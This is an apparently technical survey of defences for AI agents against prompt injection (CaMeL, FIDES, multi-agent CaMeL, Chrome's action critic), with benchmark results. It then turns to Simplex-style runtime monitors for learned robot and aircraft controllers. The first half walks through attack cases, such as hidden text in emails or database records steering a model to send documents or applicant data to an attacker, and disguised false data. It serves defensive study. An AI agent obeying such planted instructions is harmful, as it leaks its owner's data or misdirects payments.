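CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, is the best-known example of the code-then-execute pattern. It closes a gap in the dual-model pattern. Suppose an agent has to send Bob a document, and his address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model never reads the notes, so hidden text in them cannot change its plan. But the quarantined model has to extract the address, and the hidden text can make it return the attacker's address instead. The plan then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker.

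CaMeL therefore tags every value to record where it came from and who may read it. Its developers call these tags capabilities, but unlike the capabilities Hardy proposed for the compiler, they only describe a value and do not give anyone access to it.

Suppose the owner types "send Bob the document he asked for in his last message". The privileged model might write a program like this:

```
message  = last_message(sender="Bob")
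title    = ask_quarantined("Which document does this ask for?", message)
document = find_file(title)
address  = contact_address("Bob")
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The request then goes through these steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the request and the descriptions of the tools. It has not seen Bob's message and never will.
2. The interpreter, an ordinary program that executes the code line by line, fetches the message and tags it as untrusted.
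3. The interpreter passes the message to the quarantined model, which returns the title "Budget". The interpreter tags the title as untrusted too, because it comes from the message.
4. The interpreter fetches the file with that title and tags it with its permitted readers, and with the untrusted origin of the title that selected it.
5. The interpreter looks up Bob's address in the owner's contacts, which count as a trusted source.
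6. Before sending, the interpreter runs the policy for the email tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes such policies as Python functions that the interpreter evaluates at each tool call. This one checks that the address is trusted and that Bob may read the file. If either check fails, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the owner.

Suppose that Bob's message quotes a stranger's text, which contains an instruction to forward all the owner's mail. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only return text. The interpreter searches for a file with that text as its title, finds none, and stops. A cleverer instruction might make the quarantined model return "Salaries". The interpreter would then fetch the salary list, but the policy would block the email because Bob is not among the list's readers. If the instruction names some other file that Bob is allowed to read, the policy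 allows the email and he receives the wrong file.

The privileged model could also have written a program that takes the address from the message instead of the contacts. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) traces a similar program on an email with an injected prompt. The injection could not change the subject or body, and the extracted address kept its untrusted tag until it reached the sending tool. Under the policy above, the interpreter would ask the owner about the address.

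The checks also interrupt legitimate requests. If the owner has never shared the budget with Bob, he isn't on the file's list of readers, so the assistant has to ask the owner to confirm a request the owner just made. According to Willison, CaMeL's developers concede that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that frequent questions lead users to approve actions carelessly, as they already do with permission prompts.

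This design can also improve privacy. Extracting a title is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model on the owner's computer may be enough. The company that hosts the privileged model then sees the request but not the mail.

### Labels for integrity and confidentiality

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it in a Microsoft system called FIDES. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an attacker could have influenced the data. The confidentiality label can be as simple as "public" or "secret", but a list of permitted readers, such as an email's sender and recipients, is more useful.

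When the system derives new data from several sources, the result receives the most restrictive combination of their labels:

- The result is trusted only if every source is trusted.
- A person may read the result only if that person may read every source.

If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, and *R* is the set of permitted readers, then

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

For example, if Ann, Ben and Cy may read one document and Ben, Cy and Di may read another, only Ben and Cy may read a summary of both.

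Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to reply to his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't yet allowed to know the figures, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its draft can go only to people who may read both, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent cannot send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the permitted readers would be Alex and Marco, and the agent could send the reply.

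Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context window influenced a language model's answer, so FIDES cautiously gives the answer the combined label of everything the model read to produce it.

FIDES then checks each tool call against a policy. One basic policy permits a consequential action only if both the decision to act and the arguments are trusted. Another permits sending data only to people allowed to read it. The second policy alone would not stop an injected instruction from making the agent send an email, but it limits what the email can reveal.

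In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues let a sending tool run if the call satisfies either policy. An owner can then deliberately share a confidential file, because the decision came from the owner. The designer must still specify which arguments need to be trusted. In the request about Bob, an exception that checked only the address would let the salary list through, because the title is the untrusted part.

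When a simple agent with labels reads its first email, its whole context becomes untrusted, and the policy then blocks every later consequential action. FIDES avoids this by moving untrusted fields, such as the body of an email, into variables, while trusted fields stay visible. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model query it. It can also read the variable's content itself, but its context then becomes untrusted. CaMeL's privileged model cannot do this, because it finishes its program before the data arrive.

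Sometimes the plan needs only a small fact from untrusted text. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if there is one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and the planning model reads that answer. If it is yes, a second query puts the date and participants into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker can influence the plan only through the one-bit answer, which is enough to cause a calendar entry but not to add a step that sends an email.

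The guarantee covers direct data flows, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the assistant writes to an accountant only when a bill is overdue, the accountant can infer from any message that a bill is overdue. Costa and colleagues judged that preventing such inferences would require forbidding too many useful actions.

### A protected plan can carry false data

A fixed plan limits the assistant to the actions its owner asked for, but the data used in those actions may still be wrong. Costa and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. If one email contains an instruction to produce an empty summary, the quarantined model follows it. The assistant then makes only the planned tool calls, but the summary it sends to the colleague is empty.

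An attacker can misdirect a payment without injecting an instruction. If the owner asks an agent to pay the plumber's invoice, the attacker only needs to email a fake invoice with a different account number. A policy could require a trusted account number, but this would also delay every genuine invoice from a new supplier. The policy can detect that the number came from an email, but not whether it is correct. Checking the number requires an independent source, such as the account used for earlier payments.

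Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that attackers can also disguise false data as details that agents normally trust, such as an email sender's name. Against leading agent defences, injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while disguised data succeeded in up to 50%. A fake sender's name hidden in the body of a message cannot mislead a planning model that never reads the body, but it can still mislead the quarantined model that does.

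### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, is the usual test for these designs. It has 97 harmless tasks in four simulated settings (office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack) and a set of attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. Researchers measure how many harmless tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Of the attacks on an undefended agent, 152 succeeded. Hiding untrusted data in variables reduced this to 21, because the planning model could still open a variable and obey what it read. With the policy checks switched on as well, none succeeded. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that no real attack had succeeded.)

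Averaged over the four settings, the undefended agent completed 84% of harmless tasks, FIDES with its policies completed 50%, and a simple agent under the same policies completed 42%. With the reasoning model o1, which used the variables better, FIDES's lead over the simple agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

Two papers about competing systems reran CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) used an adapted version of the published CaMeL software. *Kairos* (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies enforced and also tested Progent, which generates rules over tools and their arguments.

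| Test | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | None | 152 | 84% |
| Costa and colleagues | FIDES | 0 | 50% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| *Kairos* | CaMeL | 0.4% | 40% |
| *Kairos* | Progent | 5.4% | 82% |
| *Kairos* | Kairos | 1.3% | 85% |

The rows come from different set-ups, so only comparisons within one test are reliable. Developers of a rival system also have little reason to get the best result from CaMeL. SecureClaw completed 61% of the harmless tasks in its own test, twice as many as CaMeL. Still, both reruns showed the same trade-off, with almost no successful attacks but far fewer completed tasks.

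CaMeL reduces task completion less when the models are more capable. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it with five models on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Tasks are harder under CaMeL partly because the privileged model has to write code for data it cannot look at. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format before the agents worked reasonably well.

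Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share each task. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, compared with 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The benchmark's fixed attacks are therefore too weak to show how much protection CaMeL adds to the newest models. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's score doesn't mean it is immune, since adaptive attackers in large tests have succeeded against every leading model.

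The defences also take time and computing power. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than lightweight filters. In FIDES, each question to the quarantined model adds another round of processing, and Costa and colleagues had not optimised the system for speed. Hiding long untrusted texts from the planning model offsets some of the extra processing, because that model no longer has to read them.

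Kolluri and colleagues object to how researchers usually count completed tasks. The usual comparison requires a defended agent to finish without human help but lets an undefended agent take any action. In real products, an undefended agent would need human approval before most consequential actions. They therefore propose measuring the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* human approvals. On AgentDojo, basic information-flow control reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

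Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals. It can also ask the owner to endorse a piece of text. If an email lists ten jobs, the owner can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This saves effort but makes that one decision much more important, because an owner who misses an eleventh job hidden in a long email makes the attacker's text trusted too. The measurements assume that a person would approve the actions, so they don't show how often people would make this mistake.

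### When one agent instructs another

Many products now use a team of agents, in which a coordinating agent gives parts of a task to specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the team. They asked a team of three to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack:

1. The coordinator asked a database agent for the applicants' details. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the details to an outside address.
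2. Both agents treated the result as untrusted data, and neither changed its program.
3. The coordinator put the summary into a message to a notification agent: "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the text.
4. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user. Its privileged model read the hidden instruction and wrote a program that also sent the email.

The untrusted text lost its tags when it passed from one agent to the next, and the second agent treated it as trusted. An ordinary agent has the same flaw when its request and data share one stream. Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that if a team has at least two agents and any tool that returns untrusted data, that data can change the team's plan for at least one request. The proof assumes that the agents can pass one tool's result on to another agent.

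The multi-CaMeL extension splits each message between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and variables, whose contents that model cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that includes a tool's output, and the variables keep their tags when they are passed between agents. In the AgentDojo tests with teams of agents, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the extension lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. None of these runs used CaMeL's data policies, so they tested the protection of the plan but not the rules about who may receive which data.

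### Use in products

A 2026 SC Media article by a Sophos author said that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern, and named Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI among the examples. That seems right for CaMeL itself and for products in their default settings, but it omits Microsoft's experimental versions of the same ideas and a more loosely related design at Google.

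Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an opt-in feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports on a public website, and one report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post it as a comment. If the agent is fooled into reading the file, its context then counts as private. The tool for posting comments accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment or asks a person. By default, the framework also hides the text of the bug report from the main model and has a quarantined model process it.

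The most serious limitation Microsoft lists is that the framework treats a data source as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Microsoft is considering a stricter default.

GitHub Copilot's command-line version also has experimental support for FIDES labels. Users have to enable this support, and it does not yet cover all tools. It labels public code repositories untrusted and private ones private. An agent that has read both can't post to a public place without approval.

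Google's Chrome browser borrows from the dual-model pattern and CaMeL. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that approves or rejects each action the browsing agent proposes. The critic sees a description of the action but no raw web content, so a hostile page cannot inject instructions into it directly. The planning model does read web pages, so an injected instruction can still influence the actions it proposes. Because the critic is itself a learned component, it adds a check but does not provide CaMeL's guarantee about the plan. Chrome also restricts which websites the agent can use for a task and asks the user before purchases and other sensitive steps.

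### Useful agents and lost tasks

The main objection to these designs is that they make agents much less useful. The reruns of CaMeL support this objection, and SC Media's author recalls pilot projects that failed because the agents were too constrained to be effective. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that the patterns prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models probably can't offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents can do useful work and still resist prompt injection.

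How useful a narrow agent can be depends heavily on the work. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on the data the agent reads. The sequence depends on that data in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says. Prompt injection exploits this same behavior, so a strict policy has to block these tasks unless a person vouches for the file, however good the model is.

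Better models should recover many of the failed tasks that don't depend on untrusted data. In the office setting, FIDES with GPT-4o completed 59% of tasks, compared with 75% for the undefended agent. Only a small part of that gap can come from tasks that depend on untrusted data. Much of the rest came from the model confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls. The newer models in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests performed better under similar restrictions. In banking, the gap was 46 percentage points, and much of it would remain even with a perfect model.

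This favours the narrow design for the email assistant, whose work resembles the office tasks. The narrow design matters most at the "send" level. If the assistant only saves drafts and the owner reads each one, it can reasonably use a looser defence such as Progent, which completes more tasks but lets a few attacks through. An agent that must follow whatever instructions are in a stranger's document gains little from a protected plan, because the document supplies the plan.

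## Monitors that hand control to a simpler backup

A protected plan suits an email assistant, which can drop a doubtful action or wait for its owner to approve it. Neither option works for the warehouse robot. Its network issues commands too often for anyone to approve, and a robot at full speed keeps rolling even if the software discards a bad command, so another controller has to stop it. In the pattern called runtime assurance, a monitor checks the system while it runs, and a simpler, better assured backup controller takes over when the monitor detects a problem.

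### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It was originally meant to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment and update control software on running systems. Crenshaw (2008) describes it more broadly, as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

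*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer can prove that a slow sorting program is correct, but not a fast, complicated one. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A timer limits how long it may take, and a single pass through the list checks whether the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct and usually quick.

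Control is harder to check, because no similar test can show whether a steering angle of twelve degrees is correct. In Sha's solution, the monitor checks only whether the backup could still recover after the system carries out the command. If it could, the monitor allows the command.

In the robot, the parts are:

- the learned controller, which proposes a speed and a steering angle
- the monitor, which predicts where the robot could be after the next step
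- the switch, which connects one of the two controllers to the motors
- the backup controller, which brakes in a straight line until the robot stands still

Every part except the learned controller is trusted. Sha says engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple software, that the simple software runs on time, and that it works correctly under all the faults the designers assumed. Partitioning can provide the first two. The safety argument also depends on the brakes, the speed and distance sensors, and the equations the monitor uses to predict motion.

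With this pattern, engineers don't have to prove anything about the network. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out that verifying the monitor and the backup gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller. The researchers still want some confidence in the main controller, and don't regard runtime assurance as a substitute for it.

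The pattern also works outside control loops. *GURU* (2026) applies it to teams of learned agents that do engineering work. The backup is a validated solver or a collision-avoidance algorithm, and a rules engine selects which result to use.

### States from which the backup can still succeed

A system can obey every safety rule now and still be certain to break one soon. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. They therefore distinguish allowed states, which satisfy every rule at that moment, from safe states, a smaller set from which a given controller can keep the system within the rules indefinitely.

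For the robot, the state consists of its speed *v* and the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle ahead. Every state with *d* greater than zero is allowed. If the brakes slow the robot at a rate *b*, it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so the backup can prevent a collision only if

d ≥ v²/(2b)

States that meet this condition are recoverable. The set of recoverable states depends on the backup, and a backup that could also steer around obstacles would have a larger set.

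The monitor lets the learned controller act for one more step only if every state the robot could reach by the end of that step is recoverable. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately. Under this rule, a robot that starts in a recoverable state stays in one. Any step the monitor allows ends in a recoverable state by definition. When the backup takes over, the robot is still in a recoverable state, and as it brakes, the distance left and the distance needed to stop shrink together.

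Suppose the robot travels at 4 m/s along a main aisle. It can brake at 2 m/s², a wrong command could make it accelerate at up to 1 m/s², and the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. The takeover distance follows in four steps:

1. In one step of full acceleration, the robot covers 4 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.405 m.
2. Its speed at the end of the step is 4.1 m/s.
3. Stopping from that speed takes 4.1² / (2 × 2) = 4.2025 m.
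4. The total is 0.405 + 4.2025 = 4.6075 m.

The backup must therefore take over when the obstacle is nearer than about 4.61 m, although braking from 4 m/s takes only 4 m. A monitor that used 4 m as its limit would allow another step at 4.05 m. That step could leave the robot 3.645 m from the obstacle and moving at 4.1 m/s, and it would then hit the obstacle at about 1.5 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

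A monitor can use a shorter distance if it checks the actual command instead of assuming the worst one. If the network's command is to hold the current speed, 4.40 m is enough. The shorter distance depends on the motors carrying out the command.

The calculation also assumes that the brakes work instantly and that the obstacle stands still. The table first adds a brake delay of 0.2 seconds, then a worker who walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s until it stops. Distances are rounded up to the next centimetre.

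| What the calculation includes | Takeover distance at 4 m/s | Takeover distance at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Braking only | 4.00 m | 0.57 m |
| One more step under the network | 4.61 m | 0.80 m |
| Brakes that engage 0.2 s late | 5.43 m | 1.12 m |
| A worker walking towards the robot | 8.96 m | 2.77 m |

At 4 m/s, the robot would have to start braking whenever someone came within nine metres, which makes that speed impractical in an aisle where people walk.

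Real designs sometimes skip predicting the next state. In their pendulum system, Nesti and colleagues checked only whether the present state was recoverable. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires checking the next state, but computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious. Checking only the present state caused no problems in their experiments. They also simulated the pendulum with its parameters varied by 5% to look for unrecoverable states inside the estimated set. They found none, but this kind of sampling doesn't prove that none exist.

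### Black-Box Simplex

Proving in advance that a backup works is easy for a robot that brakes in a straight line. It is much harder for a group of aircraft on crossing courses. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the proof with a check of the backup's plan at each step:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
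2. The backup extends it into a full plan, which starts with that command and ends in a condition that can last indefinitely, such as standing still.
3. A trusted checker simulates the whole plan.
4. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it in place of the previous one. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the checker keeps the previous plan.
5. The system carries out the next command in the stored plan.

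For the robot, a plan might be "follow the network for 0.1 seconds, then brake, then stay put". Only checked plans reach the motors, so the system stays safe even if both controllers are wrong, provided that the first stored plan was safe and the model of the system is accurate. The backup no longer has to be trusted, but the checker does more work and must be correct. A checker that rejected every plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove that the network keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable and the backup and checker are ideal.

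How the plan ends depends on the machine. A car can pull over and stop, and a drone can land, but a fixed-wing aircraft can do neither at short notice. In the paper's simulations of F-16 fighters, the first stored plan is for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles.

Those simulations used a learned backup that was known to be unreliable. It consisted of neural networks that imitate a collision-avoidance system, and most analysis of that system had covered only two aircraft at a time. The main controller flew every aircraft towards the far side of a circle, so that they would all meet in the middle. With three aircraft and no checker, two passed within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet (about 460 m), the three aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the unchecked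 system had a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

In a second simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle. The checker rejected the proposed plan ten times, and every robot still reached its target. The smallest gap between two robots was 1.724, just above the required 1.7.

The aircraft check simulated one exact future, so it made no allowance for wind or sensor error. Mehmood and colleagues allowed for such uncertainty with seven robots, and computing all the possible positions took about 2 ms. Aircraft need far more computation. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. At that speed, one processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn would take about 16 seconds to look a minute ahead, but the controller chose a new manoeuvre every two seconds. A late check doesn't endanger the aircraft, because they follow the stored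 plan, but the main controller's manoeuvres would rarely be used.

### Neural Simplex

In the original Simplex, the backup stayed in control until a person re-enabled the main controller, which could then make the same mistake again. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that retrains the network while the backup is in control, then returns control automatically. During retraining, the network keeps proposing commands, but they are not carried out. A simulator predicts the result of each command, and the training algorithm penalises the network for any that would have made the state unrecoverable.

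Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The backup takes over if the next step would bring a rover at full speed within 41 cm of an obstacle. That distance allows 20 cm for braking, 20 cm of clearance and 1 cm for objects between the sensor beams. Control returns to the network only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 cm away. The rover needs five steps at full speed to cover the extra 40 cm, so the backup cannot be needed again immediately.

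The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. To measure the effect of retraining, Phan and colleagues then ran the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points and ended a run as soon as the backup would have been needed.

| Result of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After about 50,000 updates | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 907 | 970 |
| Would have needed the backup | 100 | 43 | 8 |
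| Ran out of time | 35 | 50 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates, which focused on situations the rover encountered, helped more than three million further samples of ordinary training. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places, so part of the gain may come from learning one particular map.

The other test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. The backup can only switch off the pump and cannot remove insulin already delivered, so the monitor has to predict the effect of a dose before the pump delivers it. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Without the backup, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, while the retrained network never did.

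The safety argument doesn't depend on the retraining, since the monitor applies the same checks to the new network as to the old one. But if a network learns during operation, an attacker could make it overly cautious or erratic by feeding it chosen inputs, even if the monitor still prevented collisions.

### Aircraft and laboratory vehicles

Airliners used the same principle long before neural networks controlled aircraft. Sha describes the Boeing 777, which had a new, complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller that used control laws from the Boeing 747. By 2008, those control laws had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

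The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is a monitor that takes over from a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the instructor shouted "two recover" over the radio three times. At about the third call, the system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This is good evidence that a monitor and a backup can work in flight, but designers can't use it to estimate how often a neural network would trigger them.

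In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested four kinds of learned controller on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Every 50 ms, a monitor computed all the positions the car could reach in the next second if it held its current command. If any of those positions touched a wall or a traffic cone, the backup took over.

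The car crashed in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs. Of these crashes, 53 happened at the highest speed, 1.5 m/s, with controllers trained to imitate another driver, and a longer look-ahead eliminated those 53. The monitor tests whether the current command leads to a crash within a second, whereas the Simplex rule tests whether the backup could still prevent one afterwards. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that the car can therefore enter a state where every option ends in a collision. They had also not verified the backup.

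The real car had no collisions in 80 runs, but this mostly shows that the backup could drive it. The learned controllers drove only about 9% to 26% of the time, depending on the controller and the settings. Most of the track was less than a metre wide, so the monitor nearly always predicted contact with a wall.

Nesti and colleagues' 2025 rover made better use of its network. Its monitor divides the space ahead into zones. In the outer two, it corrects the network's command by limiting the speed to 1.5 and 1 m/s, and in the innermost it triggers a full stop that a person has to clear. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the stop came within one 100 ms cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more than usual, but the zones limited its speed near the walls and it completed the course without a stop.

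### When the monitor cannot see the true state

The switching rule assumes that the distance to the obstacle is known, and so do most of the experiments. Musau and colleagues gave their monitor the positions of the cones in advance. Phan and colleagues assumed that both controllers could observe the full state. A warehouse robot has to estimate the distance from its sensors. If its monitor got the distance from the same network that missed the kneeling worker, it would apply the rule correctly but treat the aisle as empty, and so allow full speed.

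A monitor can check whether the network is working under the conditions it was designed for. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of Simplex as letting the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind it hold. The simplest such checks are range checks on the input. A few lines of code can detect a frozen picture, an almost black image or a speed reading that no robot could reach. If tests have shown that the network performs poorly in dim light, the monitor can use a light meter to decide when to switch to the backup.

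Fenn and colleagues warn that simple range checks may not be enough to show that an output is safe in its context. For example, a picture of a kneeling worker has normal brightness and contrast, so it would pass range checks on both even if the component failed to recognize the worker. Designers can add more checks, but each one makes the monitor more complex and harder to verify, and the monitor was trusted because it was simple.

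A stronger remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor. In the design called Perception Simplex, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, extend, a laser scanner (lidar) and a conventional geometric algorithm look for obstacles that the network has missed. The algorithm doesn't classify objects. It only determines whether something is there, and this makes a guarantee possible. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

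y ≥ kx + b

where *k* and *b* are constants that depend on the scanner and the algorithm. Low objects are certain to be detected only at short range, and that range sets a maximum safe speed. Suppose the robot's scanner is sure to detect a kneeling worker within 5 m. According to the table above, this is enough at 4 m/s if the brakes engage at once, but not if they engage 0.2 seconds late.

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator by making the learned driver ignore a stationary obstacle in its lane. The car crashed in all ten runs without the monitor and stopped in time in all ten runs with it. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and it assumes that the sensors work.

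Another option is a novelty or out-of-distribution detector, a second learned component that recognises unfamiliar input. It could react to a new floor coating that no range check would catch. Nesti and colleagues list such detectors among the possible triggers for their monitor but did not test any. Bansal and colleagues note that estimates of a network's uncertainty can flag unreliable outputs but give no firm guarantee.

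On the robot's 576,000 images a day, a detector that wrongly flags one familiar image in a thousand raises 576 false alarms, or one every 100 seconds. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove some of them, but it would also delay the response to a real problem, and at 4 m/s the robot travels another 40 cm during each extra step. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more unfamiliar images. A detector that examines the network's activity would also miss errors like the one with the kneeling worker, whose image produced the same activity as an empty aisle.

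A novelty detector is therefore most useful as an additional trigger for slowing the robot down. If it can activate the backup but cannot override the laser scanner, its misses leave the robot as safe as it was without the detector, and its false alarms only delay it.

### Separate sensors or shared ones

Engineers disagree about how much a monitor should rely on the main system's own information. Nesti and colleagues kept camera images out of their monitor because lighting and perspective distort images and estimating distance from them is error-prone. A laser scanner measures distance directly, and certified scanners that need no learned software are available. According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards for cars and aircraft prohibit the safety layer from using unverifiable information from a learned component.

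A monitor can be less independent of the component it checks than it looks. The network that steered Nesti and colleagues' rover received the same three laser distances as the monitor, and the camera was used only to detect the sign at the end of the course. If the laser scanner had wrongly reported a clear corridor, it would have misled both the network and the monitor. The software also discarded every laser point higher than the rover.

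The argument for letting a monitor share the main component's inputs is that a simple sensor gives it too little information. Fenn and colleagues describe a traditional aviation pattern in which the monitor reads those inputs to judge whether the main component's output is valid. A laser scanner can detect an object near the car, but not which side of a lane marking it is on. In Bansal and colleagues' second experiment, the obstacle stood in the neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger. The learned driver finished the route in all ten runs without the monitor, but with the laser monitor the car braked to a halt in nine out of ten.

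Their alternative, Synergistic Simplex, lets the monitor use the lane markings that the network detects. For an obstacle in the next lane, the monitor now releases the throttle instead of braking hard, and the car finished seven of the ten runs. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds as long as the information the monitor takes from the network and the function it guards don't feed into each other. Lane detection meets this condition because the obstacle detector doesn't use it. The condition rules out any earlier processing stage that the obstacle detector depends on, because one fault there could disable both the detector and its monitor.

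The guarantee covers only cases in which the obstacle detector fails alone. As an invented example of lane detection failing too, suppose a lane fault leads to dangerous driving 20% of the time, an uncorrected missed obstacle does so 90% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the monitor that uses the shared lane markings half the time. When both faults are present, the probability of danger is 92% without a monitor, 56% with that monitor and 20% with the separate laser monitor.

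Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, much like one with faulty brakes, and so falls outside any Simplex guarantee. That is fair for a motorway, but in their experiment a single network produced both outputs from the same scene, so glare or a printed pattern could plausibly spoil both at once. They assumed correct lane markings in the experiments and did not test this.

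A shared learned signal is fairly harmless if it can only add a stop, but the lane markings cancel stops. For the warehouse robot, a separate scanner with final control over stopping is the better choice, because stopping causes little disruption and people kneel in the aisles. Sharing is easier to justify for a car on a motorway, where a needless emergency stop can cause a crash.

### Needless switching and unsafe transitions

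Every cautious assumption enlarges the region in which the backup takes over, which tempts operators to shrink it. Nesti and colleagues set the rover's side zones smaller than its front zone because larger side zones would have caused many false stops in their corridor, which was about two metres wide. They judged the smaller zones acceptable because the network could not command more than 1 m/s on its own.

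Designers can reduce needless switching without giving up the guarantee, for example by using a more capable backup. When Mehmood and colleagues simulated four aircraft, the original collision-avoidance networks kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, far more than necessary. Black-Box Simplex let them pass 1,600 feet apart and stay much closer to their intended routes, because it intervened only when no safe plan was available.

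Another approach is to let the learned controller correct its route. In Synergistic Simplex, the monitor can send the overlooked obstacle's position to the planning software and request a new route. If the new route passes the check, the car follows it; otherwise it brakes. In a separate simulation, the car completed 29 of 39 routes this way. The method works only if the planner responds before the car reaches the braking zone, and the network in the main experiment could not accept obstacle positions from the monitor.

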